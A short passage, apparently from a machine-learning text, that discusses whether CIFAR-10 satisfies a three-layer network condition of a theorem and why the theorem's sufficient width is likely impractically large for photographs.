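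Of the conditions in the table, the three-layer one is the most plausible for real photographs. CIFAR-10 would satisfy it as long as no photograph is just a brighter or darker copy of another. However, the width that the theorem proves sufficient could be far larger than that of any practical network. It grows with the fourth power of the data matrix's largest singular value, which is large for photographs because their pixel values are all positive, so the image vectors point in broadly similar directions.
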